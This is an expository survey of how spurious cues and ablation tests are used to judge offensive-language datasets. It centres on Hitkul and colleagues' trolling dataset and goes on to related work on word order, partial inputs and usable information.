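Hitkul, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Trawling for Trolling*, applied both the word counts and the ablations to offensive language. They mainly wanted to build a dataset that distinguished trolling from hate speech. They argued that existing datasets ignored trolling, and that platforms sometimes banned people for hate speech when they had only been trolling. They also wanted to show that their dataset lacked the kind of cue that Niven and Kao had found.

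They did not collect new posts on a large scale. Instead they relabelled random samples from five existing datasets:

- the tweets of Davidson and colleagues
- the Founta tweets
- the Jigsaw comments, from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles
- Why Swear, a collection for studying what vulgar words do in a text
- a set of tweets about the MeToo movement against sexual harassment.

The researchers chose the Why Swear dataset because it was likely to contain vulgar words used inoffensively. They took 2,000 texts from each dataset and added 1,000 from RoastMe, a Reddit forum where people insult each other's appearance. The first round of labelling found too few serious insults and too little hate speech, so they drew another 2,000 comments from Jigsaw's more offensive categories.

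A doctoral student and two research assistants independently labelled every text. Their instructions told them to consider the whole text and not just the presence of very offensive words. The researchers removed duplicates, blanks and texts in other languages, and also 495 texts on which the annotators could not agree. That left 12,490 texts in five classes:

| Class | Definition | Texts | Share |
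|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No trolling, mockery, insult or threat | 5,053 | 40.5% |
| Trolling | Meant to disrupt, start a conflict or insult for amusement | 4,537 | 36.3% |
| Profanity | Swearing not aimed at a person or group | 1,582 | 12.7% |
| Derogatory | A serious insult without a threat or an expression of hatred | 862 | 6.9% |
| Hate speech | Hatred of people for their identity, or a threat of violence | 456 | 3.7% |

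Agreement between the annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.59, which Hitkul and colleagues called moderate. They disagreed mostly about severity. In about half of the texts labelled derogatory, one annotator had chosen trolling, and in roughly 36% of the texts labelled hate speech, one had chosen derogatory.

The guidelines themselves sometimes decide such cases by word choice. They class "you're so gay" as trolling, but class a remark telling someone to stop acting like a "f-g" as derogatory, explicitly because of the word used. But a joke about white people counts as trolling even though it contains the n-word, because annotators were to judge what the joke as a whole was mocking. A model that treats a slur as evidence of a more serious class is therefore partly following the guidelines, and the slur would remain a strong cue even if every annotator applied them perfectly.

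### Scrambled words, missing words and shuffled labels

Hitkul and colleagues trained their models on 80% of the texts and tested them on the rest. Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, reached an accuracy of 64.4%. Of two neural networks older than BERT, one that read individual characters reached 68.3% and one that read words reached 70.4%. BERT reached 75.3%, against a majority baseline of 40.5%. Its weighted F1 was 0.73, but this average counts each class in proportion to its size, so it is a poor measure of how well BERT classified the 456 hate speech texts.

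They then ran three ablations with BERT. Two used the trained model and altered only the test texts. One of these put the words of each text in random order, and the other deleted each word with a probability of one half and kept the rest in order. For the third, they shuffled the labels among the texts and trained BERT again.

| Ablation | Retrained | Accuracy | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.3% | 0.73 |
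| Labels shuffled | Yes | 40.2% | 0.23 |
| Words scrambled | No | 62.4% | 0.58 |
| Half the words deleted | No | 60.8% | 0.56 |

They did not try Heinzerling's fourth change, replacing content words, and they shuffled all the labels without first shuffling just a tenth of them.

By Hitkul and colleagues' criteria, a clean dataset should have few strong cues, and performance on it should drop appreciably with each ablation. If scrambling had made no difference, they wrote, BERT might have been working like a bag-of-words model, whose input records which words occur but not their order. If deleting words had made no difference, BERT would have depended on only some of the words in each text.

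BERT's accuracy fell by about 13 points with scrambled words, 14 with missing words and 35 with shuffled labels. Hitkul and colleagues inferred that BERT relied on the whole message, and concluded that the dataset was "largely devoid of spurious statistical artefacts". Whether the results support this conclusion depends on how much accuracy a model that relied on word cues would have lost in the same tests.

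They also compared text lengths, because Twitter messages tend to be shorter than Wikipedia comments and a model could use length to guess the class. The distributions were similar in all five classes, apart from a few very long texts.

### From pairs of answers to single texts

The first criterion, few strong cues, required a new version of Niven and Kao's measures. In the argument test every question comes with a right and a wrong answer, so one can ask which of the two contains "not". A tweet has no wrong twin to compare it with. Hitkul and colleagues kept the names of the measures but changed what they count:

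applicability(k) = number of texts that contain k, provided that all of them belong to the same class

productivity(k) = share of those texts that the trained model labels correctly

coverage(k) = applicability(k) / n

strength(k) = coverage(k) × productivity(k)

Here k is a single word or a sequence of two or three words, and n is the number of texts. In the argument test, "not" could appear in thousands of correct and incorrect answers and still be a cue, as long as it appeared more often in one group than the other. In the new version, a word counts as a cue only if all the texts containing it belong to one class. One text labelled harmless is enough to disqualify a slur, even if the text only quotes the slur or the label is wrong.

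Productivity also has a different meaning here. In the argument test, it was calculated from the dataset alone. But a word that occurs in only one class predicts that class perfectly by definition, so Hitkul and colleagues used BERT's predictions instead. If a misspelling occurs in only one text and BERT labels that text correctly, the misspelling gets full productivity, whether or not BERT used it. Multiplying coverage by productivity cancels the applicability, so strength is the number of correctly labelled texts that contain the word, divided by n.

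Suppose a dataset has 1,000 texts, of which 100 are hate speech. A slur appears in 60 of the hate speech texts and three of the others. Guessing "hate speech" whenever the slur appears would be right 95% of the time, but the slur's applicability is zero because of the three exceptions, so it doesn't count as a cue by this measure. A misspelled name that appears in one hate speech text and nowhere else does count, with an applicability of 1 and, if the model gets that text right, a strength of 0.001.

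Something very similar happened in the real data. These are some of the strongest cues that Hitkul and colleagues found for each class:

| Class | Training texts | Test texts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | "diagnosed", "getup deep dish" | "programme", "friends work NICU" |
| Trolling | "scumbag Ban", "push revert nt" | "create elearnign" |
| Profanity | "spiritual", "know hell" | "eno", "find shirt want" |
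| Derogatory | "little better m", "letting smell like" | "HACK" |
| Hate speech | "ALIVE", "die soon" | "Kim Kardashian vandals" |

Most of these cues look accidental. Several entries in the full lists overlap, such as "friends work NICU" and "surprisedcongrats friends work", and apparently come from the same message. Hitkul and colleagues noted that most of the strongest cues occur in fewer than ten texts. That is less than 0.1% of the dataset, so a model could gain little by learning any one of them. Hitkul and colleagues regarded the absence of strong single-word cues as a good sign.

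They were surprised that swear words did not top the list for the profanity class, but sensibly explained that people who use such words as insults also put them in derogatory texts and hate speech. The measure cannot detect these swear words because a word that appears in several classes is not exclusive to any of them, however unevenly it is distributed.

Another of their own tables shows how uneven the distribution can be. They searched the texts for Hatebase terms and grouped the terms by the kind of group they refer to. The figures are percentages of the texts in each class:

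| Terms about | Normal | Profanity | Trolling | Derogatory | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 15.3 | 15.8 |
| Gender | 3.0 | 8.9 | 20.0 | 35.9 | 20.2 |
| Disability | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Ethnicity | 9.0 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 8.9 | 10.3 |

Terms about sexual orientation are about 50 times as common in hate speech as in normal texts. As a group they appear in all five classes, so they would have an applicability of zero if treated as a single cue. A rare term in the group may appear in only one class, but the common ones probably don't. Terms for ethnicity hardly separate hate speech from normal texts, perhaps because Hatebase includes so many everyday words.

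The percentages correspond to about 343 texts with a sexual-orientation term. About 204 of these texts (59%) are derogatory or hate speech, although these two classes make up only 11% of the dataset. The terms are about equally common in both classes, so they don't help distinguish one from the other.

Hitkul and colleagues wrote that the high share of such terms in hate speech made it necessary to examine them as possible cues, which a model might learn instead of the context. They acknowledged that the strongest cues for derogatory texts and hate speech included profane words, and called this "a cause for concern". They were reassured because most of these cues were phrases of two or three words, and long phrases seldom recur. But a rare phrase can contain a very common swear word, and a model is more likely to learn the word than the phrase.

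The exclusivity rule could also hide cues that come from the choice of sources. The MeToo tweets are overwhelmingly normal, while Jigsaw supplied most of the trolling and hate speech. Words typical of Wikipedia's editors, such as "revert" and "vandals", could therefore help a model guess the class, much as "football" did in the Waseem and Hovy data. "Revert" and "vandals" both appear in the lists of strongest cues, but only inside longer phrases. If "revert" appears in even one normal comment, the measure will not count the single word as a cue.

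### Counting every text that contains the word

A less restrictive version of the measures was available by the same year. Schulte, Binau and Derczynski (2020), in *Maintaining Quality in FEVER Annotation*, adapted them to FEVER, a dataset of short factual claims. Each claim has one of three labels, depending on whether Wikipedia supports it, refutes it or does not contain enough information. They counted every claim with a given word, whatever its label, and defined productivity as the share that has the most common label among them. *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* (2022), which applies the method to Czech data, puts this as a formula:

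productivity(k) = largest number of texts with k in any one class / number of all texts with k

A large class would dominate this calculation even if a word had nothing to do with the label. Schulte and colleagues therefore drew random samples with the same number of claims for each label, repeated this ten times and averaged the results. They also subtracted the score expected by chance, 1/m for m labels, and called the difference utility. The utility of "not" is 0.53 in FEVER, where its productivity is 0.86, and 0.11 in the argument test. However, the word appears in only 4% of FEVER's claims.

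Of the 14,320 words and word pairs they examined, about 85% occurred with only one label, and none of those appeared in more than 1% of the claims. The exclusivity rule would have selected these rare words and pairs and excluded "not".

The same approach works for the percentages that Hitkul and colleagues published. In a sample with equal numbers from all five classes, about 46% of the texts with a sexual-orientation term would be hate speech, which gives a utility of 0.26. The terms are much better at separating the two most serious classes from the other three. About 90% of the texts that contain one would be derogatory or hate speech, compared with 40% of the whole sample, but the terms would appear in only about 7% of the texts.

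Even with every text counted, the ranking depends on how one combines a cue's usefulness with its frequency. *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* ranks words by the harmonic mean of productivity and coverage, which is high only if both are high. The top word in the translated FEVER claims is the Czech for "is", whose productivity of 0.34 is almost exactly what one would expect by chance with three labels. The Czech for "is not" has a productivity of 0.91 but ranks 21st because it appears in only 2% of the claims. Schulte and colleagues replaced productivity with utility, so that words would not score well merely for being common, but "to", "an" and "and" still ranked above "not".

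They also tried a measure based on information theory, which gives less weight to frequency and ranked "only" and "not" highest. From all their measures, they judged FEVER to be "somewhat free" of superficial artefacts. They acknowledged that this was hard to reconcile with the work of Schuster and colleagues, who had predicted whether FEVER's claims were true using only the claims and no evidence.

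## What a fall in accuracy under ablation can show

If a task requires part of a text, and a model does just as well without that part, the model must be getting its answers some other way. This inference is sound as long as the task does require what the experimenter set out to destroy and the ablation does destroy it. Niven and Kao relied on this inference when they withheld the argument from BERT and its accuracy barely changed.

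Hitkul and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on their trolling dataset fell in all three ablations, and concluded that the dataset contained few artefacts. That does not follow, because damaging the text can destroy word cues along with everything else in it.

### A keyword model under three ablations

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 texts of ten words each, and 400 of them are offensive. Every offensive text contains the word "muppet" once, and no harmless text contains it. A model that relies only on this word labels a text offensive if the text contains it and harmless otherwise.

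On intact texts this model is always right. Scrambling a text moves "muppet" but doesn't remove it, so accuracy stays at 100%. If the experimenter deletes each word with a probability of one half, "muppet" remains in about 200 of the offensive texts. The model gets these and all 600 harmless texts right, so its accuracy falls to 80%. For the last ablation the experimenter shuffles the labels and retrains the model. No word predicts the label any more, so the model can do no better than always answering "harmless", which is right 60% of the time.

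Now suppose the cue is the phrase "absolute muppet". The model flags a text only if the two words appear together in that order, and no harmless text contains both. Scrambling a ten-word text can place the two words in 10 × 9 = 90 equally likely ways, nine of which put "muppet" directly after "absolute". The phrase therefore remains intact in a tenth of the offensive texts, or about 40, and accuracy falls to 64%. Random deletion leaves both words in a quarter of the offensive texts, or about 100, so accuracy is 70%.

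| | Intact | Words scrambled | Half the words deleted | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that knows "muppet" | 100% | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Model that knows "absolute muppet" | 100% | 64% | 70% | 60% |
| Always answering "harmless" | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The phrase model's accuracy falls by at least 30 points in every test. Its dataset therefore counts as clean under the rule that accuracy should drop appreciably with each ablation, even though a single phrase decides every label and the model only detects that phrase.

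The deletion test is also a poor measure of how few words a model depends on. Hitkul and colleagues expected accuracy to hold up under deletion if BERT depended on only some of the words in each text, but the first model depends on one word in ten and still loses 20 points. If each offensive text had three different cue words, any of which was enough, at least one would survive in seven texts out of eight and accuracy would be 95%. A small fall suggests that the text offers the same evidence in several words, and a model that relies on a single word usually loses more accuracy.

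### The trolling results again

A classifier that always answered "normal" on the trolling dataset would have an accuracy of 40.5%. Its F1 would be 0.58 for that class and zero for the other four, giving a weighted F1 of 0.23. After label shuffling, BERT had an accuracy of 40.2% and a weighted F1 of 0.23, which means it had learned to give the most common answer.

Any dataset would produce this result, however many artefacts it contained, because shuffled labels are unrelated to both the cues and the meaning of the texts. The test can reveal a mistake in the experiment if a model beats the baseline on random labels. But the 35-point fall that Hitkul and colleagues reported is BERT's original lead over the baseline.

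The other two falls look smaller when set against that lead:

| | Accuracy | Points above baseline | Share of BERT's original lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, intact texts | 75.3% | 34.8 | 100% |
| Naive Bayes, intact texts | 64.4% | 23.9 | 69% |
| BERT, words scrambled | 62.4% | 21.9 | 63% |
| BERT, half the words deleted | 60.8% | 20.3 | 58% |
| BERT, labels shuffled | 40.2% | −0.3 | None |

BERT kept almost two thirds of its lead when the words were in random order. That put it close to Naive Bayes, which is usually a bag-of-words model. The two scores are only two points apart, and with about 2,500 test texts, chance alone could move either one by about a point.

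Much of BERT's accuracy on this dataset can therefore be achieved from the words alone. The 13-point fall shows that BERT also used word order, since a bag-of-words model gives the same output whatever the order. BERT may have used the order to identify who was insulting whom, or only to recognise rude phrases such as "absolute muppet". A classifier that used single words for most texts and short phrases for the rest could produce similar figures, provided that many texts contained more than one cue.

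Hate speech makes up less than 4% of the texts, so these figures would hardly change even if BERT recognised it purely by its slurs. The figures also do not show whether the words BERT relied on are artefacts.

### Patterns that a partial input cannot reveal

Withholding part of the input has the same limitation. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from the first, the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers often look for artefacts in such data by training a model on the hypotheses alone. Some had also taken a low score from that model as evidence that a dataset was difficult or well made.

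Feng and colleagues built versions of SNLI with a glaring artefact that such a model cannot find. In one of them, six code words give away the label, but only in combination:

| Code word in the premise | With B in the hypothesis | With D | With F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follows | Neither | Contradicts |
| C | Contradicts | Follows | Neither |
| E | Neither | Contradicts | Follows |

Each code word appears once with each label. In the most extreme version, the dataset contains only these nine combinations. A model that sees only one half of the input can then do no better than guess, and counts of single words don't predict the label either. With both halves, a model can score 100% even though there is nothing to understand.

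Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier reached 88.3% accuracy with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the "hard" examples, which the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The right answer is "contradicts" because the boy in the full premise is smiling at the camera. The most similar training examples also had children smiling at cameras.

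Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because the noun looks useless to a person. That is debatable, since people tend to smile for cameras. Either way, the hypothesis-only test had not detected it.

Words in an offensive post can combine much as words in a premise and hypothesis do. In some dataset, "you" and the name of a group might each be equally common in abusive and harmless posts but occur together only in abusive ones. Counting single words would not reveal either as a cue. Random deletion would break up three quarters of the pairs, and the fall in accuracy would look like evidence that the model had been using the whole post.

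### How much word order a task needs

Whether high accuracy on shuffled text is suspicious depends on the task. "Idiot an are you" is still recognisably an insult, so a model may not need word order to detect it. Word order matters more when the task is to identify who insulted whom, because "He called me an idiot, so I left" and "I called him an idiot, so he left" report different events in almost the same words.

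Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, measured how far several tasks depend on order. They used GLUE, a collection of language tests on which models were already outscoring people, and trained BERT and two of its relatives on six tasks with two possible answers. For each model they kept only examples that it had answered correctly, with equal numbers of both answers, and then shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. Accuracy therefore started at 100%, and guessing would give 50%. They defined the sensitivity of a model to word order as

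sensitivity = (100 − p) / (100 − b)

where p is the accuracy after shuffling and b is the baseline, here 50. A sensitivity of 0 means that shuffling made no difference, and 1 means that it reduced the model to guessing.

| Task | Question | Accuracy after shuffling | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 0.99 |
| RTE | Does one text follow from the other? | 75.7% | 0.49 |
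| QQP | Do two questions ask the same thing? | 83.2% | 0.34 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences say the same thing? | 83.9% | 0.32 |
| SST-2 | Is this film review positive? | 84.0% | 0.32 |
| QNLI | Does this passage answer the question? | 89.4% | 0.21 |

The closest equivalent for BERT on the trolling dataset is 12.9 / 34.8, or 0.37, which would put it near the middle of the table. The comparison is rough because Hitkul and colleagues did not restrict their test to texts that BERT had classified correctly.

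CoLA is a useful check that the shuffling works, but accuracy falls there for an unusual reason. The models classified nearly all the shuffled sentences as ungrammatical, which was surely correct, but half their answers were scored as wrong because the experiment kept the original labels. Shuffling an offensive text can also change its correct label, for instance by attaching a "not" to a different part of the sentence, and any accuracy lost this way does not show that the model made a mistake.

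Classifying film reviews as positive or negative is the task most like detecting offensive language, because each example is a single text and some words are strongly loaded. Pham and colleagues took the reviews that a RoBERTa classifier labelled correctly in all five shuffled versions, and used a tool called LIME to find the word that contributed most to each label. When a dictionary listed that word as positive, the review was always positive, and when the dictionary listed it as negative, the review was negative 94% of the time. They estimated that at least 60% of all the reviews could be labelled correctly from this one word alone.

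The estimate is probably too generous. The dictionary covered only about 57% of the chosen words. LIME also picked each word because it had pushed the classifier towards an answer already known to be correct, so this selection partly accounts for the close match between word and label. Someone without the classifier would not know which word to look at.

Pham and colleagues argued that a model that truly understood language would refuse to classify a shuffled sentence or would have to guess. That is a reasonable expectation for grammar but a strange one for film reviews or insults, because people can often get their general meaning even when the words are shuffled.

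### Damaged text is also unfamiliar text

BERT was trained on ordinary sentences. When it misclassifies a scrambled one, the correct label may depend on the lost word order, or BERT may perform poorly on text unlike its training data, even when the words alone are enough to determine the label.

Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) separated the two causes in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*. They trained BERT on intact texts and tested it on texts with the words in random order. They then used a program to search for the order of the jumbled words that was most likely according to the language model GPT-2, and tested BERT again on the result. The program had no access to the original order, so it could use only the words and what GPT-2 had learned about English in general.

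| Task | Original order | Random order | Order inferred from the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 91.9% | 80.7% | 86.0% |
| QNLI (questions and passages) | 90.7% | 74.8% | 86.4% |

Inferring the word order recovered nearly half of the accuracy lost on film reviews and almost three quarters of that lost on QNLI. That much of the loss cannot be due to missing information. Whitammer and colleagues concluded that the trained models need word order to perform well, but that the order adds little information to the words. Part of BERT's 13-point fall on the trolling dataset could have the same explanation.

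Researchers can even produce a fall deliberately, by training a model to be much more sensitive to damaged text, without making it any better at reading intact text. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, studied RoBERTa on MNLI, a dataset like SNLI with more varied texts. They made 100 scrambled versions of each sentence pair, and RoBERTa gave the right label to at least one version for 98% of the pairs. After they trained it to be as uncertain as possible about scrambled sentences, that share dropped to 33%, about what a model would get by always giving the same answer. Accuracy on intact pairs stayed at 91%. Pham and colleagues got a smaller fall by first teaching RoBERTa to notice swapped words. Its accuracy on shuffled film reviews fell from 84% to 77%, but its accuracy on intact reviews did not improve (94.2% on average, compared with 94.5%).

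Damaging a sentence can also add information to it. *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing*, a 2025 study of metaphor detection, found that several language models were more accurate on sentences shuffled in one particular way than on the originals. The oddness of the shuffled sentences may have served as a sign of metaphor.

One remedy for unfamiliarity is to retrain the model on damaged texts. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, compared the two designs by deleting every noun, either from the test texts only or from the training texts as well. These are some of RoBERTa's scores:

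| Task | Intact | Nouns deleted from test texts | Nouns deleted from training and test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 92.6% | 71.0% | 82.0% |
| QQP | 91.3% | 72.6% | 84.2% |
| SST-2 | 94.6% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| MRPC | 88.7% | 82.4% | 80.2% |
| RTE | 70.0% | 53.8% | 47.3% |

On QNLI, retraining halved the fall, from 21.6 points to 10.6. The retrained model evidently found evidence in the remaining words that the original model did not use, or could not use in such damaged sentences. Retraining did not help on RTE, where the retrained model did worse than random guessing, so it apparently learned nothing from the damaged texts.

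Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that a model trained on partial inputs is a different model from one trained on full inputs. Its accuracy shows how well the remaining text predicts the label, but not whether the full-input model uses that text in the same way. Testing the full-input model on ablated text avoids this problem, but the test can't show whether accuracy fell because the model relied on the removed text or because the input was unlike its training data.

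Their solution was to replace a part instead of removing it. They swapped the premise of one pair for the premise of another, which leaves two normal but unrelated sentences. A model that uses the premise should then change its answer to "neither". They found that models did not always exploit the cues in their training data, and that the extent varied by dataset. GPT-3's answers depended less on the swapped part as it received more solved examples, even though its accuracy on normal test data improved.

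### Language models that fill in what is missing

Accuracy that survives ablation is also weaker evidence of a shortcut in recent language models than in older ones, because recent models can often work out what the experimenter removed.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 chose correctly 55.7% of the time on ARC, a test of school science. Balepur and colleagues also read 180 of the explanations that three of the models wrote on ARC. Some relied on superficial cues, such as picking the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false options or tried to guess the question. When a model tried to guess the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it chose the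 right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training. The models' written explanations passed three standard checks but may not reflect how the models reached their answers. Still, reconstructing a question and then answering it is hardly the behaviour that partial-input tests are meant to catch. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, now prompts the model to guess the missing question and uses a second prompt to check the guess.

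*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) reports tests on 3,543 fixed expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean with their characters scrambled. Models frequently explained the meaning correctly but failed to restore the exact order. A language model might likewise recognise a scrambled insult by recovering its meaning, in which case an unchanged score would not be evidence of a keyword rule. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) gives a similar warning about program code. A model's summaries of shuffled code may still score reasonably well because a one-sentence summary needs little more than the topic, so the score does not show that the model processes code as a bag of words.

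A third possibility is that the model memorised test examples during training and may recognise them from fragments. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tests large language models with Talman and colleagues' deletions and with shuffling, and checks for such contamination. It also includes new hypotheses written by two models that are not among those tested.

None of these experiments used offensive language, but they weaken any argument that a large language model must be spotting keywords if it can still classify damaged posts.

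### Controls

The first control, reporting each score as a share of the lead over the majority baseline, requires no further experiments. It would have shown at once that label shuffling was uninformative about the trolling dataset. Repeating the test also helps when chance plays a large part. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra three times on all 522 tasks in its benchmark of questions about images and other media, with the media removed. GPT-6 Astra passed 67 tasks at least once but only four on all three attempts. The paper concluded that the model was mostly getting two-way questions right by luck.

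A bag-of-words model trained on the intact texts gives a lower limit for what vocabulary alone can achieve. Naive Bayes provides this limit for the trolling dataset, with 69% of BERT's lead. A second simple model that also counts two- and three-word phrases would catch cues like "absolute muppet". If it scored close to 75.3%, BERT's sensitivity to word order would be much less impressive.

Retraining BERT on scrambled texts would be a stronger version of the same control. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, compared how much a model can learn from texts before and after altering them, and found that word order made little difference to the difficulty of SNLI. If a retrained BERT recovered to about 75% accuracy on scrambled trolling texts, the dataset would not require word order, whether or not the original BERT used it.

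Retraining can also expose cues that an off-the-shelf model hasn't had a chance to learn. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts* (2025) describes training a model on the text of some test questions, without the images, and testing it on the rest. This raised the model's score by 17.9 points on a benchmark whose questions were built from templates. On MMMU, another benchmark, the model learned little, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without seeing the image. Many of those answers may come from general knowledge, since the dataset apparently has no learnable pattern that would explain them.

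An experimenter who deletes particular words, such as slurs, needs to compare the fall in accuracy with the fall from deleting an equal number of other words from the same texts. Any deletion makes a text shorter and stranger, so only the difference between the two falls can be attributed to the slurs. The benchmark designers used a similar control when they removed whole questions. On the template-based benchmark, removing the questions that a blind model could most easily exploit widened the gap between models with and without images more than random removal did, but on MMMU it worked no better than random removal.

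The most direct way to check whether a task still makes sense on damaged texts is to have people do it. Sinha and colleagues asked two experts to label 200 scrambled sentence pairs from MNLI. The experts got 58% and 38% right, compared with about 33% for guessing. RoBERTa had labelled all 200 correctly, but only because the researchers had chosen scrambled versions that it got right, so the comparison exaggerates its advantage. A fair comparison would use scrambled texts picked at random. For the trolling dataset, it would also have to allow for the annotators' frequent disagreement over the intact texts. BERT's 62.4% would be hard to explain without a shortcut if people could do little better than guess on the scrambled posts, but it would be no sign of one if they could still classify most of them correctly.

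## Measuring how much of the label a list of offensive words carries

In a targeted ablation, the experimenter treats a chosen list of words, such as slurs and swear words, differently from the rest of the text, whereas scrambling a text or deleting half its words affects the whole text at once. The experimenter can keep only the listed words to test whether they are sufficient to predict the label, or remove only those words to test whether they are necessary.

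### Why the two tests need not add up

Suppose every offensive text in a dataset contains both "muppet" and "shut up", and no harmless text contains either. A model can then label every text correctly using only "muppet", or using everything except "muppet". The word is sufficient for predicting the label but not necessary, because "shut up" provides the same information.

In another dataset, half of the texts contain "muppet", half contain "you", and a text is offensive exactly when it contains both. If the two words occur independently, a quarter of the texts are again offensive. Half of the texts with "muppet" are harmless, so a model given only that word can do no better than always predicting "harmless". The same is true of a model given everything except "muppet".

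| | Whole text | Only "muppet" kept | Only "muppet" removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both phrases give the label away | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the combination does | 100% | 75% | 75% |

In the second row, the word "muppet" doubles the chance that a text is offensive, from 25% to 50%, but using the word alone gives an accuracy no higher than the majority baseline, which is 75% in both datasets. This is because guessing "harmless" is still no less accurate than guessing "offensive" when the word appears. A measure based on the model's probabilities would show the word's effect.

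### Usable information

Ethayarajh and colleagues use a measure called usable information, which Xu and colleagues defined in 2019. It is the number of bits by which the input can reduce a given kind of model's uncertainty about the label. The older concept of mutual information puts no limit on the model's abilities. Encrypting a text leaves the mutual information between text and label unchanged, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But BERT can't decrypt it, so the usable information for BERT falls.

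The measure starts from how surprising the correct label is to a model. If the model gave that label a probability p, the surprise is −log₂ p bits. This is 0 for a label the model was certain of, 1 for a probability of one half and 3 for one eighth. Usable information is the difference between two averages of this quantity:

H(Y) = lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y) that any model f in the family V can reach

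H(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any model f in V can reach

I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

V is a family of models, such as all the versions of BERT that fine-tuning could produce. The symbol ∅ stands for an empty text, and f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to label y given the input x. The first line is the predictive entropy without the input, and the second is the predictive entropy with it.

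Nobody can search a whole family for its best member, so researchers fine-tune two models and treat them as the best. They train one on the texts and their labels. They train the other on the same labels with every text left blank, so that it can learn only how common each label is. For each held-out text, they then compare the probabilities that the two models give to the annotators' label. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the difference the pointwise information of that text:

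PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

Here g is the model trained on blank texts and g′ is the model trained on real texts. The average over all held-out texts is an estimate of the usable information.

In a dataset where annotators labelled 5.8% of tweets hate speech, the model trained on blanks gives that label a probability of 0.058, a surprise of 4.11 bits. If the other model reads a tweet with that label and gives the label a probability of 0.8, the surprise falls to 0.32 bits, and the tweet's pointwise information is about 3.8 bits. If the model instead gave the label a probability of 0.02, the pointwise information would be about −1.5 bits, because reading the tweet made the label less probable. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the sentences with the most negative values had wrong labels.

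In both "muppet" datasets, a perfectly trained model would get 0.81 bits of information about the label from the whole text. In the dataset where each phrase gives the label away by itself, the model would also get 0.81 bits from "muppet" alone and 0.81 from the rest of the text, which add up to twice the total. In the dataset where only the combination gives the label away, it would get 0.31 bits from each part, or 0.62 in total, and would get the remaining 0.19 bits only by seeing both parts together.

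Usable information, measured in bits, also reflects changes in confidence that don't show up in accuracy. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained several models for too long on SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, usable information fell to its lowest point while accuracy had dropped only slightly. The models had become less sure of correct answers before they began to give wrong ones.

### Fifty words in the Davidson data

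In the best-known use of the measure on offensive language, Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a sufficiency test on the tweets that Davidson and colleagues had collected with the Hatebase word list. They found that the full tweets contained 0.724 bits of BERT-usable information about the three labels. When they removed every word except 50 "(potentially) offensive" ones, 0.490 bits remained.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing the total uncertainty in the labels. The class shares of 5.77%, 77.43% and 16.80% imply a label entropy of about 0.96 bits.

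| | Bits | Share of label entropy | Share of what BERT gets from full tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label entropy | 0.96 | 100% | – |
| Full tweets | 0.724 | 76% | 100% |
| 50 words only | 0.490 | 51% | 68% |

About two thirds of the information about the label that BERT can extract from a tweet is therefore available from a list of 50 words, without grammar or context. The other 0.234 bits are what the rest of the tweet adds once BERT has the listed words. The rest could provide much more on its own if it repeats evidence those words already give. Ethayarajh and colleagues did not report the necessity test that would settle this, which gives BERT the tweets with all 50 words removed.

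The total also doesn't show which labels the words help to predict. A model that identified every "neither" tweet but gave no information about which of the others were hate speech would have about 0.65 bits, more than the 50 words provide. Many of the harmless tweets were collected because they contained everyday Hatebase words such as "bird", which are not among the 50. Reducing such a tweet to the listed words would leave an empty text, which strongly suggests the label "neither". The words could therefore reach 0.490 bits mainly by separating rude tweets from polite ones, while doing little to distinguish hate speech from other rudeness.

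Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the words by hand after what they call a "cursory review" of the dataset. Their main text describes the list as common racial and homophobic slurs, but the list in the appendix also includes sexist insults, several forms of the f-word, "redneck" and "porn". It has 48 entries rather than 50, and many are forms of the same word, so it contains closer to 20 distinct words. It also leaves out some words that their later test ranked among the most influential, such as "c-nt" and "queer". Another list might well have retained more than 0.490 bits, so that figure is not an upper limit on the information vocabulary carries about the label.

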